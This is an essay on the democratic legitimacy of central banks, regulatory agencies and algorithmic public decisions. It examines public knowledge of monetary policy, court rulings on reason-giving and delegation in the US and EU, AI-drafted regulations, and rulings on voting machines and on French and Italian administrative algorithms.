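The public knows very little about monetary policy. *Central Bank Communication with the General Public* (Blinder, Ehrmann and colleagues, 2022) reviews the evidence. In a 2009 survey, Dutch households judged whether each of eleven statements about the ECB's main objective was true or false. On average, they got fewer than five right, worse than the five or six expected from random guessing.

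In another survey, 6% of German respondents correctly answered all three multiple-choice questions about the ECB, including one about its main objective. Many Italian households thought the ECB's main goal was economic growth. In New Zealand, where inflation targeting began, most firm managers knew neither who ran the central bank nor what its objectives were.

Cause and effect are even harder for the public to understand. American households in one study thought that an increase in the Fed's interest rate would raise inflation, although the Fed raises the rate to reduce inflation. The researchers suggest that people see both higher prices and more expensive loans as bad, and expect bad things to go together. But more than 40% of US consumers had expectations about inflation, unemployment and interest rates that roughly fitted Taylor's formula, although few of them would have heard of it.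 People can have a reasonable sense of how a central bank behaves and still do badly on questions about it.

Major announcements don't reach many people either. In July 2021, the ECB finished a long review of its strategy and changed its inflation target. Most euro-area households heard nothing about the bank in the next two months, and many of those who did could not recall what they had heard. When the Fed announced a new approach to inflation in 2020, only a few respondents in a US survey reported hearing any news about monetary policy that day.

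Knowledge about central banks is also unequal. Blinder and colleagues combined 13 sets of statistical results from nine papers. More educated people knew more in 85% of the sets, and people with higher incomes knew more in 69%. This matters for legitimacy because changes in interest rates affect people differently. When rates rise, a builder may lose her job while a retired saver earns more interest. If only richer and better-educated people know enough to complain, the central bank will hear mostly from them.

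### Why success breeds inattention

Part of this ignorance is a sensible response to good policy. Following inflation takes time, and a household gains almost nothing by finding out whether it is 1.5% or 2%. In Britain, the share of households who said they had "no idea" what inflation would be in a year rose from around 10% in the early 2000s to nearly 20% by 2019, after a long period of fairly low inflation. In New Zealand, firms knew more about inflation if they faced more competition or were about to change their prices.

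When inflation rose in late 2021, Google searches for the word jumped in Germany, Canada and the United States. In *Tell Me Something I Don't Already Know* (2025), Michael Weber and colleagues compared randomised trials from several countries over time. They found that as inflation rose in advanced economies, households and firms became better informed about it, so telling them about inflation or monetary policy changed their expectations less.

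People can pay attention to inflation and still misjudge it. From 2004 to 2015, people in the euro area thought on average that prices were rising by 9.5% a year, while the official rate averaged 1.8%. With errors this large, people cannot tell from their own shopping whether the bank has met its target, so they have to rely on the statistics office and on journalists.

Randomised trials suggest that people can learn from information about inflation and monetary policy. In one American trial, households that received a simple fact, such as the latest inflation rate or the Fed's target, lowered their inflation forecasts by 1.0 to 1.2 percentage points on average. Reading a newspaper article about a Fed meeting had about half the effect of reading the Fed's own statement or learning its target. The effects had typically disappeared after six months.

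Explanation also affects what the public expects and understands. Michael Ehrmann and colleagues told some survey respondents about the ECB's new objective, which changed how much inflation they expected and how confident they were that the bank would keep prices stable. The effect was markedly stronger when respondents also received an explanation of the objective and of what monetary policy does. In online experiments with the Bank of England's inflation report, people understood more when the text used simpler language and everyday examples, such as linking the value of the pound to the cost of a foreign holiday.

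These trials show what people can understand if the message reaches them. Blinder and colleagues point out that the design guarantees the message will reach them, which removes what may be the largest obstacle in real life. The results are therefore better evidence that the public can understand an inflation target than that it currently does.

### Does the ignorance matter?

On a reassuring reading, the public's limited understanding of a central bank hardly undermines the bank's legitimacy. Lazar's publicity requirement asks whether a reasonably competent person could find out how those in power use their power, and inflation targeting meets that standard well. The target is public, the statistics appear every month, and bank officials answer legislators' questions. The trials suggest that ordinary people can grasp the objective in a few minutes, and the searches in 2021 suggest that many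 will look for information when prices start to hurt them.

Central banks may have a legitimacy deficit that good results hide. Milton Friedman asked in 1962 whether a democracy could tolerate so much power in a body free of democratic control. Low inflation may have kept people from asking the same question. Tucker warns against relying on results alone, because every public policy occasionally fails, and an institution needs legitimacy to hold together when that happens. Trust in the ECB dropped substantially after the 2008 financial crisis and was slow to recover. At the start of 2021, before inflation took off, slightly fewer than 40% of Americans had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the Fed. These figures measure only perceived legitimacy, however, which is also part of Tucker's concern about policy failure.

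The inflation that followed the pandemic severely tested support for central banks. It peaked at 9.1% in the United States in June 2022 and at 10.6% in the euro area that October. Legislators criticised the central banks, but neither the US Congress nor the British Parliament took back control of interest rates or abandoned the existing goals. This suggests that support for central banks did not depend entirely on good results. But it is weak evidence of tacit consent in Simmons's sense, because many people did not know what the central bank was for.

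The reassuring reading is more convincing for setting interest rates to meet an inflation target. Legislators can explain that task, and journalists and opposition parties can see when the bank misses its target. The reading is less convincing for the powers that central banks acquired or expanded after 2008, when they bought trillions in bonds and took on a larger role in keeping the financial system stable.

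Money and Banking notes that US law gives the Fed no numerical target for financial stability, and that much of the relevant information is confidential because it concerns particular banks. Outsiders therefore cannot judge the Fed's work on stability as they judge its work on inflation. Bond purchases are harder to explain than interest rates and may have larger effects on the distribution of wealth, for example by raising the prices of houses and shares, which benefits people who already own them. Tucker would keep such operations as small and simple as the objective allows, and have the legislature approve any major distributional effects in advance.

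Some central bankers agree that central banks have taken on too much. Kevin Warsh, then President Trump's nominee to chair the Fed, told senators in April 2026 that the Fed should focus on price stability and stay "in its lane", according to Axios' *Fed nominee Warsh endorses independence from White House as Trump declines off-ramps* (2026). But a narrow mandate can be a problem in a crisis. If a central bank is the only institution able to stop a run on the banks within hours, its officials will probably act whether or not the legislature anticipated the situation. Tucker proposes deciding beforehand who may extend the bank's powers in an emergency.

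### The German court and the bonds

The ECB's bond purchases led to an unusually direct legal demand for reasons. The bank began buying government bonds on a large scale in 2015, when inflation was far below its target. It held about two trillion euros of them when Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on the programme in May 2020. The complainants based their case on their right to vote. They argued that a European institution that went beyond the powers Germany had transferred to it was exercising power that no German voter had authorised.

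The court objected that the ECB had not shown that it had weighed the programme's aim against its side effects, including those on savers, pensions, house prices, public debt and companies that might otherwise have gone bankrupt. It did not find that the bank was illegally financing governments. The court gave the ECB three months to show "in a comprehensible and substantiated manner" that the side effects were not disproportionate. Otherwise, Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, would have to stop taking part. The judges also refused to follow the European Court of Justice, which had approved the programme in 2018.

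That summer, the ECB published an account of a meeting at which its governors had discussed these costs and benefits. It also let the Bundesbank give the German government and parliament further documents, some of them confidential. In July, a large majority of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, declared itself satisfied, and the purchases continued. In 2021, the constitutional court rejected a request for further enforcement.

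The court wanted reasons for the bond purchases that other institutions could assess, and did not require most Germans to understand the purchases themselves. Elected representatives assessed those reasons on the public's behalf, as Tucker's account suggests they should. The side effects the court listed were largely distributional, and a programme that affects so many people's savings and homes is far from the narrow technical task that justifies insulating a central bank from politics.

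Critics of the ruling also had good arguments. The ECB serves the whole euro area, and if every national court could demand its own justification, the bank might be unable to act. Members of the Bundestag had a strong incentive to approve, since a refusal might have set off a financial crisis. Their vote shows that they accepted the bank's explanation, but it is much weaker evidence that they understood it.

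### The dispute over the Federal Reserve

In the United States, the dispute is over whether the president can remove the people who set interest rates. Trump has repeatedly demanded lower rates. In August 2025, he became the first president in the Federal Reserve's 111-year history to try to fire a governor. He tried to remove Lisa Cook, one of the seven governors, over an accusation that she had committed mortgage fraud before she joined the board. Cook denies it, and prosecutors have not charged her.

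The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026) left Fed governor Lisa Cook in office while the litigation continues. The majority held that Congress may protect governors from dismissal without cause, and that Trump had failed to give Cook notice of the evidence and a chance to respond. It reasoned that otherwise any alleged misstep could become a pretext for removal, which would affect how governors voted. It also held that the Fed must both be and appear independent. This fits the argument from time inconsistency, since people who suspect that politicians control interest rates will expect higher inflation even if the suspicion is wrong.

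The vote was 5–4, and on the same day the court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that presidents may fire the heads of other agencies at will (Associated Press, *What the Supreme Court's ruling in the Cook case means*, 2026). The majority based the exception for the Fed largely on history, especially the independence of the national banks that Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816. That history may settle what the Constitution permits, but it does not show that today's citizens have authorised the Fed or understand it. The law firm Jones Day (2026) says it is unclear how much executive power the Fed may use while its governors are protected from being fired at will. Its work as a bank regulator is therefore more open to challenge than its control of interest rates.

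The court did not decide whether the accusation against Cook would be sufficient cause, and it left Trump free to try again with a fairer procedure. In October, the White House set up a three-member committee to investigate her, which includes Trump's chief economic adviser, Kevin Hassett. Cook's lawyers called the committee "demonstrably biased" (Rugaber, 2026, *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up*). On 17 November, they announced that she would not attend its December hearing (ABC News, 2026, *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing*). The administration has threatened to go ahead without her.

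Warsh has become chair. In July, he said the Fed would remain independent and try to bring inflation down, which made the cuts Trump wanted unlikely, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve Chair Warsh emphasizes political independence, signals focus on inflation* (2026).

Both sides can appeal to democracy. Voters elected Trump, who promised cheaper borrowing, and never elected Cook. But an elected Congress wrote the law that protects her, and it could repeal that law if voters wanted the president to control interest rates. Tucker's account supports the second argument, because a president who replaces governors to get lower rates changes the mandate without the public debate that a new law would require.

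Voters need to know little about monetary policy while politicians leave the central bank alone, but they need to know more when a president tries to take control of it. Blinder and colleagues cite research showing that popular support helps central banks resist political pressure. They also report that Trump's tweets criticising the Fed between 2017 and 2019 received a larger and more favourable response than his other tweets. In a randomised trial, people who read such tweets moved their long-run inflation expectations further from the Fed's target. To see what is at stake in Cook's case, a voter has to know why anyone would want to keep a president from setting interest rates. Someone who believes raising rates causes inflation would probably be glad to see a governor replaced by one who will cut rates.

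## What must regulatory agencies explain, and to whom?

Anyone can compare a central bank's inflation target with the published statistics, but most regulatory agencies have no such numerical target. The US road safety agency has to issue standards that are "practicable" and "meet the need for motor vehicle safety", and people can argue for decades about whether a given standard does. American law deals with this mainly through a procedure that doesn't require most citizens to understand the agency's rules. Congress sets the agency's task in a statute. The agency publishes a proposed rule, anyone may comment on it, and the agency answers the comments and gives reasons for its final version. If someone sues, a court reviews those reasons.

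### How clear must the mandate be?

The US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, which may not delegate it. But Congress may give an agency discretion in carrying out a law if the law contains what the Supreme Court in 1928 called an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The Court has struck down statutes for failing this test only twice, both times in 1935 (*FCC v. Consumers' Research*, Harvard Law Review comment, 2025).

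In *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the case behind that comment, the Supreme Court restated the test by six votes to three. Judges ask whether Congress has made clear the general policy and the limits of the agency's power, and whether "the courts and the public" can tell if the agency has obeyed. They expect Congress to give more guidance for a power over the whole economy than for a technical detail, such as what counts as a country grain elevator.

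The case concerned a fund that subsidises phone and internet services for rural areas, poor households, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Telecommunications companies pay for it and may pass the cost on to customers. The statute sets no rate and requires only that the payments be "sufficient". For the first quarter of 2022, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) set the rate at 25.2% of the companies' projected revenue. The challengers argued that Congress had to set a rate or a cap itself.

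The majority replied that "sufficient" sets both a minimum and a maximum for the FCC, because the statute also describes who should benefit and limits the fund to services that are essential, affordable and already common in American homes. A spending cap would be easier to understand, but if Congress set it high enough, the agency could do almost anything below it. Tucker's inflation target avoids this problem because it gives the central bank a goal, whereas a spending cap doesn't specify what the money is for.

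The FCC also relies on a private company, owned by an association of telecommunications companies, to estimate the fund's costs each quarter. The challengers said the FCC approved the company's figures so routinely that the company really set the rate. The Supreme Court held that requiring the agency's approval before the figures take effect is enough, however freely the agency approves them. It added that a lack of corrections is hard to interpret, because the FCC might be paying no attention, it might settle disagreements informally beforehand, or the company's task might be so narrow that there is little to disagree about.

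An agency could use this reasoning to defend officials who approve everything an AI system recommends. But the company in this case works under detailed FCC rules and must ask the FCC whenever a rule is unclear. The developer of the housing model chose what the model would predict, which is a much larger decision than estimating a cost. So if caseworkers almost never depart from the model's scores, the narrowness of the task cannot explain why.

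### Reasons that a judge can test

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 then requires the agency to publish its proposal in the government's official journal, invite written comments and consider them. According to *Deliberative Rulemaking* (Wagner, West and colleagues, 2021), judges since the 1970s have also expected the agency to explain why it rejects comments that challenge a rule's factual or legal basis.

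*State Farm* (1983), the leading case on what counts as an adequate reason, was about airbags. In 1977, the road safety agency ordered carmakers to fit either airbags or automatic seatbelts, a requirement it thought could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. It expected 60% of new cars to have airbags. By 1981, carmakers were planning to put automatic belts in about 99% of cars, most of which drivers could detach and leave detached. The agency decided that the requirement might achieve too little to justify its cost of roughly $1 billion and withdrew it, and insurers sued.

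The Supreme Court found the withdrawal arbitrary because the agency had not shown a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". Even if detachable belts were useless, the agency still believed that airbags worked, and it had written nothing about requiring airbags alone. Lawyers defending the withdrawal suggested reasons in court, such as the difficulty of fitting airbags in small cars. The Court refused to consider them because the agency had not given them when it made the decision.

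The judges could see that the agency had skipped an obvious option without an engineer's understanding of airbags. Anderson's test of whether someone has answered an objection relies on the same skill. The judges left more technical questions to the agency, such as whether studies of people who had chosen to buy cars with automatic belts could predict how other drivers would behave. The agency could still withdraw the requirement again if it found better reasons.

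Until 2024, courts deferred to agencies on some legal questions too. Under the doctrine from the 1984 *Chevron* case, they accepted an agency's reading of an unclear statute if that reading was permissible. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may find the agency's view persuasive. They still defer to the agency's policy choices and findings of fact. If Congress left a choice to the agency, the court checks that the agency stayed within its authority and reasoned properly.

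Under these rules, a court reviewing the housing model would decide for itself whether "urgent need" can mean a high risk of homelessness within a year, or whether the law leaves that choice to the agency. It would be much more reluctant to question how well the model predicts homelessness. *Loper Bright* therefore gives people outside the agency more control over the model's purpose than over its accuracy. A commentary in the Yale Journal on Regulation suggests this change helps explain why the Court has lost interest in tightening the intelligible principle test. The other likely reason is the major questions doctrine, under which agencies need clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance.

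### The European rules

Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires legal acts to state their reasons, and the Charter of Fundamental Rights makes giving reasons part of a right to good administration. The European Court of Justice has long held that the reasons must let the people concerned see why an institution acted and let judges review the decision. The reasons need not cover every relevant fact. For a general rule, describing the situation and the aim can be enough.

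The court has sometimes looked at who supplied the expertise. In 1991, it ruled on a dispute between the Technical University of Munich and the customs authorities over whether the university could import a Japanese electron microscope duty-free. The European Commission had found that a European company made an equivalent. The Commission admitted that it always followed its expert group on such questions because it had no other source of information. Nothing showed that the group's members knew the chemistry and biology for which the university needed the microscope. The court annulled the Commission's decision, partly for this reason and partly because the Commission had given the university no chance to put its case and had not explained its decision adequately.

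The European judges were stricter than the American court that ruled on the FCC's private company. They treated routine approval as a reason to check whether the adviser was competent. By analogy, an agency that always follows a model would have to show that the model is good at the particular task.

The *Meroni* judgment of 1958 limits what an institution may delegate. The High Authority, which ran the European Coal and Steel Community, had let two private bodies run a scheme that charged steelmakers a levy to subsidise imported scrap metal. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged its bill and won. The court held that the High Authority could delegate clearly defined executive tasks that it could check against objective criteria, but not wide discretion, because the delegate's choices would then replace the High Authority's and responsibility would pass to the delegate. It also could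 not use delegation to escape its own duties, such as the duty to give reasons.

The court relaxed this somewhat in 2014, when it let the EU's securities regulator ban certain bets on falling share prices in emergencies. It stressed that the legislation set precise conditions and that courts could review each ban. Under *Meroni*, the housing agency could more easily defend a model that applied criteria the agency had chosen than one whose developer had decided what counts as need, or one that had derived its criteria from old case files.

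### Who reads the reasons?

Agencies often explain their decisions at such length and in such technical language that few people outside the field can use the explanations. Wendy Wagner, a law professor at the University of Texas, argues that the law encourages this. In The Regulatory Review's *Incomprehensibility and the Law* (2020), she describes a "comprehension asymmetry", in which a speaker could clarify information much more easily than the audience could but does not want to. The law punishes a company for hiding a fact from a regulator, but seldom for burying it in thousands of pages.

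The rules on comments and judicial review make this worse. A company that wants to be able to sue later has to raise every conceivable objection in its comments, and the agency has to answer them and document its answers in case a court reviews them. Rachel Augustine Potter, a political scientist who reviewed Wagner's argument for The Regulatory Review, says agencies and commenters end up writing texts that neither side can absorb. *State Farm* has also contributed, because the agency lost for leaving out one alternative, and a cautious government lawyer will want the next explanation to discuss all of them. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, blames Congress and the courts for never requiring anyone to filter this material.

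Legislators may not understand even the mandate they voted for. *Incomprehensible!* (2019), by Wagner and Will Walker, argues that a bill can pass more easily when hardly anyone understands it, because its flaws are then hard to find. Tucker's requirement that legislators understand what they delegate would rule out such a bill, but the intelligible principle test would allow it if judges could later make sense of it.

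The people who do read proposals are mostly those with money at stake. Wagner and colleagues cite research on a set of air pollution rules, in which companies contacted the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) an average of 84 times per rule before it published a proposal. Public interest groups were largely absent at that stage. Industry then filed 81% of the comments and public interest groups 4%, with public interest groups commenting on fewer than half of the rules. *Inequality in Agency Rulemaking* (Carpenter, Dagonel and colleagues, 2024) examines more than 260,000 comments on rules under the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial regulation law Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis. Wealthier organisations were more likely to take part and more successful in changing the rules.

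Ordinary people send comments in large numbers, but usually because an organisation has asked them to. Devin Judge-Lord found in *Public Pressure* that 100 organisations, most of them public interest groups, had prompted more than 80% of all public comments. Such campaigns can show an agency that many people care, but are less likely to show that it has misread a study.

Agencies respond to some comments. *When Will They Listen?* found that, on rules with large economic effects, agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. Requests for clearer wording succeeded more than half the time, and requests for substantive changes succeeded less often. An agency may have spent years on a proposal before publishing it, and a change that nobody could have anticipated may require another round of comments. In a study of 125 rules at three agencies, Wagner and colleagues found that officials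 took participants seriously, often in discussions before or after the formal comment period. But the researchers could not establish whether everyone affected had a representative in those discussions.

Legally, an agency must give reasons that courts and organised intermediaries can test. The Supreme Court came close to stating this standard in a 2019 case about the census, when it said agencies owe reasons that "can be scrutinized by courts and the interested public". The standard is weaker than Lazar's publicity requirement, because a trade association's lawyers can test a 900-page explanation in a week that a reasonably competent citizen might be unable to follow.

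A citizen can reasonably rely on this arrangement if some intermediary shares her interests. For the air pollution rules, often no group represented the people breathing the air. Courts do not make up for this lack of representation, because they review only the rules that someone challenges. Wagner's *Revisiting the Impact of Judicial Review on Agency Rulemakings* examined 90 such rules and found that courts had reviewed 8% of them. That figure understates the courts' influence, since agencies write every rule knowing that someone might sue. Bagley's *The Procedure Fetish* argues more generally that lawyers exaggerate how much strict procedures contribute to agencies' legitimacy and accountability.

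To change the incentives, Wagner proposes that courts drop doctrines that reward obscurity and defer more to agencies whose rules are comprehensible. She also proposes that agencies appoint proxies to speak for large, unorganised groups. *Loper Bright* has narrowed the proposal on deference, because courts can no longer reward a clearly written rule by deferring to the agency's view of the law. The proxies look more promising for the housing agency. A tenants' advocate with access to the model's data and a paid statistician could test the agency's reasons for the 14,000 refused applicants, who could not do so themselves.

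### Can machine learning meet the same standard?

If the law requires only reasons that courts and specialists can test, an opaque model may satisfy it. *Regulating by Robot* (Coglianese and Lehr, 2017) makes the best-known version of this argument. A machine-learning system needs a mathematically stated goal. If officials derive that goal from the statute, the system has a more precise instruction than most agencies get from Congress. Officials also decide whether to use the system and can stop using it, so they have not given up their authority. Unlike the coal producers covered by a 1930s law, the system has no business of its own to favour. That law let the producers set wages and hours for their competitors, a power the Supreme Court struck down.

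Coglianese and Lehr (2018) argue in *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* that an agency can satisfy the law by explaining an algorithm's purpose, design and basic functioning, without explaining each output. Courts already defer to agencies that use complicated statistical models, provided that the agencies justify the method and show that it works. Coglianese (2021) adds in *Administrative Law in the Automated State* that a responsible automated government might make more expert and more accountable decisions than the present one. Coglianese and Lai point out in *Assessing Automated Administration* that human officials also make serious errors.

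The argument's proponents accept that it has limits. Machine learning finds patterns but does not by itself establish causes, so an agency that wants a rule to change people's behaviour still needs evidence that the rule will do so. Coglianese and Lehr also want officials to keep ways of engaging empathetically with the public.

Critics have mostly objected to what happens before a system reaches a court. Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger argued in 2019 that governments make policy when they buy machine-learning systems, but treat the purchase as routine procurement, without public comment or published reasons. The housing agency did this when it bought its model. The model's mathematical goal was clear, but nobody had derived it from the statute. Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron argued in 2021 that agencies are entitled to wide discretion largely because of their expertise, and weaken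 their claim to it when they hand their work to systems they do not understand.

Many systems also do work that courts hardly ever examine. Bell (2021) describes a tool that the US securities regulator uses to look for repeated insider trading. The tool flags suspicious market movements, and an official reviews the output. American courts rarely review an agency's decision not to investigate someone, so if the tool consistently overlooked one kind of trader, the agency might never produce any reasons for a judge to read.

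Despite these objections, Coglianese and Lehr are probably right that a careful agency could defend an opaque model in court if it explained why it chose the model's goal and what alternatives it had considered. Accuracy figures alone would not be enough, because the agency could still have ignored overcrowding, much as the road safety agency ignored airbags. But passing a test that only two statutes have ever failed is weak evidence of legitimacy, and an agency could pass it while the families whom the model scores have no one to speak for them.

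### When AI writes the reasons

Coglianese and Lehr wrote about systems that make predictions, but language models can also write the rule and the reasons for it. In December 2025, the US Department of Transportation showed more than 100 of its staff how to draft regulations with a version of Google's Gemini, according to ProPublica. The presenter reportedly said that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work. At a meeting the next month, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, set a 30-day goal for turning an idea into a complete draft ready for White House review. "We want good enough," he said, according to notes of the meeting. By then, the department had used AI to draft an aviation rule, which it had not yet published.

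One employee recalled that the presenter also called most of what goes into the preambles of the department's rules "word salad". An agency uses the preamble to answer comments and give its reasons, so courts and intermediaries test that part. Wagner might well agree that much of it is unreadable. She wants agencies to write less and more clearly, but a model makes it easy to write more.

The Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, had a similar plan. Its leaked presentation, reported by The Washington Post in July 2025, proposed using AI to help eliminate half of all federal regulations. But four senior technology officials in the administration told ProPublica they knew of no plan to extend AI rule-writing to other agencies, and one dismissed the transportation department's claims as marketing. In August 2026, the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) issued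 a policy on how its staff use AI internally. The department's inspector general, its independent watchdog, will write separate rules for its own office.

Under existing law, judges can deal with a rule that an AI has drafted badly. If the draft cites a nonexistent study or overlooks an obvious alternative, *State Farm* applies as it would to a careless official's work. A well-drafted rule is harder to deal with, because the requirement to give reasons has worked partly through the effort of writing them. An official who had to write 200 pages defending a decision would often discover its weak points, and a decision with no good defence was difficult to write up. A language model can produce a competent defence of almost any decision after someone has made it.

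The Supreme Court has rejected reasons that officials did not really hold. In the 2019 census case, the commerce secretary said he wanted to ask about citizenship to help enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. The evidence showed that he had decided to add the question long before, and had then looked for a department willing to request it. The Court called the explanation contrived and sent the decision back. But the challengers had obtained internal emails and testimony, which courts seldom allow. Judges normally look only at the official record and do not ask how an official reached a decision.

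Human staff have always drafted explanations for their superiors to sign, so a rule can have genuine reasons even if a model wrote the first version. A responsible official must have understood those reasons and been willing to change the rule if they turned out to be wrong. That requires people who know the subject, and the transportation department had a net loss of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers, in the year after Trump returned to office.

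The intermediaries will also have to keep up. Trade associations can afford to check more rules, and AI may help small groups read proposals they would once have had to ignore. But a group with two lawyers will still have to decide which objections are worth making, and it will have less time for each rule if agencies can draft one in 20 minutes.

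## When have courts required that people understand a machine?

Under American agency law, it is enough that judges and specialists can test an agency's reasons on the public's behalf. When a machine is involved, a few courts elsewhere have required that ordinary citizens, the officials in charge or the person affected be able to follow what it did. The strictest of these rulings is about voting machines.

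### A count that anyone can check

In the German federal election of 2005, about two million people voted on computers made by the Dutch company Nedap. A voter pressed a key, and the machine stored the vote only on a memory module. When voting ended, the machine added up the votes and could print the totals. The interior ministry had approved the machines after a federal technical institute examined them, but it refused to release the test reports, citing Nedap's company secrets. Two citizens challenged the election.

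In March 2009, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the country's use of electronic voting machines had violated the constitution (Bundesverfassungsgericht 2009). The court held that elections must be public, so every essential step has to be open to examination unless another constitutional interest justifies an exception. Citizens must therefore be able to check, "reliably and without special expert knowledge", how voting machines record and count votes.

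The court's main reason was that voting is the act by which citizens transfer power. Members of parliament, ministers and officials all get their authority through a chain that begins with the election, so a fault in the election affects every later link. The court required the state both to run the election properly and to make it possible for voters to satisfy themselves that it had.

The judges also compared the risks of paper and computer voting. Rigging a paper election takes a lot of effort and carries a high risk of discovery, because it means tampering with ballots in front of witnesses. But one change to a computer program can alter every vote on a machine, or on every machine that runs the same program, and people without training would struggle to notice.

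The court held that the government's safeguards, which were testing a sample machine, sealing the equipment and prosecuting fraud, could not replace checking by citizens. Publishing the source code could not replace it either, since only specialists could evaluate the code. They would do so long before election day, and a voter would still not know what had happened to her own vote.

The court did not ban voting machines. A machine could print each vote on paper for the voter to check before casting it, then drop the paper into a box for a later recount. Voters could also mark ordinary ballots that a scanner then counts. In either case, the public does not need to understand the software. In 2006, the computer scientists Ronald Rivest and John Wack had proposed a similar standard called software independence, which requires that an undetected error in the software cannot cause an undetectable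 error in the result.

Suppose faulty software has changed the totals on one voting machine in 20. Officials pick 60 machines at random from a large number and count the paper records by hand, and anyone who can count can watch them do it. The chance that they miss all the faulty machines is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%.

The court accepted some exceptions. It allowed postal voting, even though nobody can watch the voter fill in her ballot, because it lets more people take part, which is also a constitutional aim. It also allowed officials to do some preparatory work on the results without the public present. But it did not accept preventing accidental counting errors as a reason for an exception, because a machine with a paper record could prevent them too. It also saw no constitutional need for a result soon after the polls close, and noted that German officials counting by hand usually had one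 within hours.

The court found the voting process unconstitutional because citizens could not check it, but let the election result stand. Nothing suggested that the machines had malfunctioned or that anyone had manipulated them, and the court thought the possible effect on the seats was too small and uncertain to justify removing members of an elected parliament.

### Does the rule extend beyond elections?

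Much of this reasoning depends on an election's role in deciding who controls the institutions that correct other mistakes. If a voting machine falsifies the result, the winners go on to write the election laws and run the ministry that approves the machines. The mother whom the housing agency refused can, at least in principle, go to a court that does not owe its position to the housing model. The agency's decision may be wrong, but it does not put anyone's right to govern in doubt.

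People can also find the correct vote count without the machine, but they have no comparable way to check a model's score of a family's need. Caseworkers could assess a random sample of applications without seeing the scores, but if their assessments differed from the scores, it would not be obvious which were wrong.

Other parts of the reasoning are easier to extend. A faulty model repeats the same error across all 20,000 applications, while a biased caseworker affects only the files she handles. The court also based its requirement partly on the rule of law, under which citizens must be able to see what state bodies do. That supports some openness in every public decision, but requiring that laypeople be able to check each one would go much further, and few tax assessments or drug approvals would meet that standard.

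The judgment is therefore a good precedent for requiring that citizens can check the delegation itself, but a weaker one for requiring that they can check every decision made under it. It would apply almost directly to an AI system that counted ballots or decided which signatures on postal votes were genuine. For the housing model, the closest equivalent would be a record that any resident could read, stating who gave the model its power and on what terms.

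The court also held that parliament itself must decide whether elections may use voting machines and on what basic conditions. A ministry may settle the technical details, which change quickly. German legislators had met this requirement, but the ministry's regulation was at fault because it did not ensure that anyone could check the machines.

### The official who has to explain

French law places more of the burden on officials. From 1978, France banned public services from making fully automated decisions about individuals, according to *Algorithms, AI systems and public services* (2024), a report by the Defender of Rights, the country's independent rights watchdog. In 2018, the government wanted to relax this rule for large numbers of routine decisions, such as income tax calculations, and parliament passed a law that, under certain conditions, let agencies base individual decisions solely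 on an algorithm.

A group of senators challenged the law before the Constitutional Council, which reviews whether legislation is constitutional. They argued that a self-learning algorithm can revise its own rules, so the administration would not know which rules it had applied. They said this would in effect hand the administration's rule-making power to the software.

The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018) upheld the law, on the ground that officials may use an algorithm only to apply rules and criteria they have defined in advance. The Council stressed three conditions for relying on an algorithm alone:

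- The agency must tell the person that it used an algorithm and, if she asks, describe the algorithm's main features. If it can't do so without revealing a protected secret, it may not rely on the algorithm alone.
- The person must be able to appeal to the administration, which may not base its second decision solely on the algorithm. A judge can also demand information about how the algorithm works.
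- The algorithm may not process sensitive data, such as data about health, ethnic origin or political opinions.

The Council then required the body responsible to keep control of the algorithm and its changes, so that it can explain to the person "in detail and in an intelligible form" how it processed her case. An agency therefore may not rely solely on algorithms that can revise their own rules "without the control and validation" of that body. This leaves room for a machine-learning model that learns from data once and then stays fixed until officials approve a new version.

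The housing model could satisfy the rule about self-revision, because it does not change between applications. The duty to explain would be harder to meet, because the agency can list the records it used and describe the steps it followed but cannot say why the result was 64. The Council did not specify how detailed an explanation must be. The model may also fail at an earlier stage, since the agency never defined its criteria in advance. The criteria came from the software company's choice of what to predict and from the model's training.

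This standard resembles the one in *Meroni*, the European case about delegating to private bodies, because an authority that does not know which rules it is applying has delegated more than a routine task. The standard also gives the applicant an official who must be able to answer her questions, which the German remedy would not. But it protects her only if the official really understands the system.

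The Defender of Rights doubts that agencies always have the necessary skills and time, and gives an example from university admissions. Most French institutions rank applicants with a tool that the ministry provides. The political science school Sciences Po Bordeaux built its own, which compares a student's grades with the average in her class. In 2023, students from a programme that widens access to higher education made up 19% of the applicants eligible under the school's algorithm, but only 3% of those who would have been selected with the ministry's tool. The designer of the school's tool called the method "a sociological choice". An institution that adopts the ministry's tool also makes such a choice, perhaps without realising it.

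The ban on sensitive data has gaps too. The Defender of Rights points out that discrimination law protects people on grounds such as family status and economic vulnerability, which data protection law does not treat as sensitive. An agency could therefore comply with the ban and still use a model that scores single mothers lower than other applicants.

### Must a court be able to understand it too?

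Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, went further in some respects. After a 2015 school reform, the education ministry used software to assign thousands of teachers to posts. Some complained that they were posted far from home while lower-ranked colleagues got the places they wanted, and that nobody could tell them why.

In April 2019, the Council of State ruled for the teachers. It thought automating a large, standardised procedure was desirable, but held that an algorithm that makes administrative decisions must be "knowable", including who made it, how they made it, which data it uses and how it sets priorities. The ministry had to translate its formula into the legal rule behind it, rather than just hand over the formula, so that citizens and judges could understand it. Because it was impossible to understand how the software had assigned the posts, the judges held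 that the procedure was invalid on that ground alone.

The teachers therefore did not have to prove that the software had made a mistake, which they could hardly have done without knowing how it worked. In further rulings that December, the court held that a company supplying software to the state cannot use trade secrets to prevent this kind of disclosure. It also required that a person be able to check the decision and, if necessary, overrule it.

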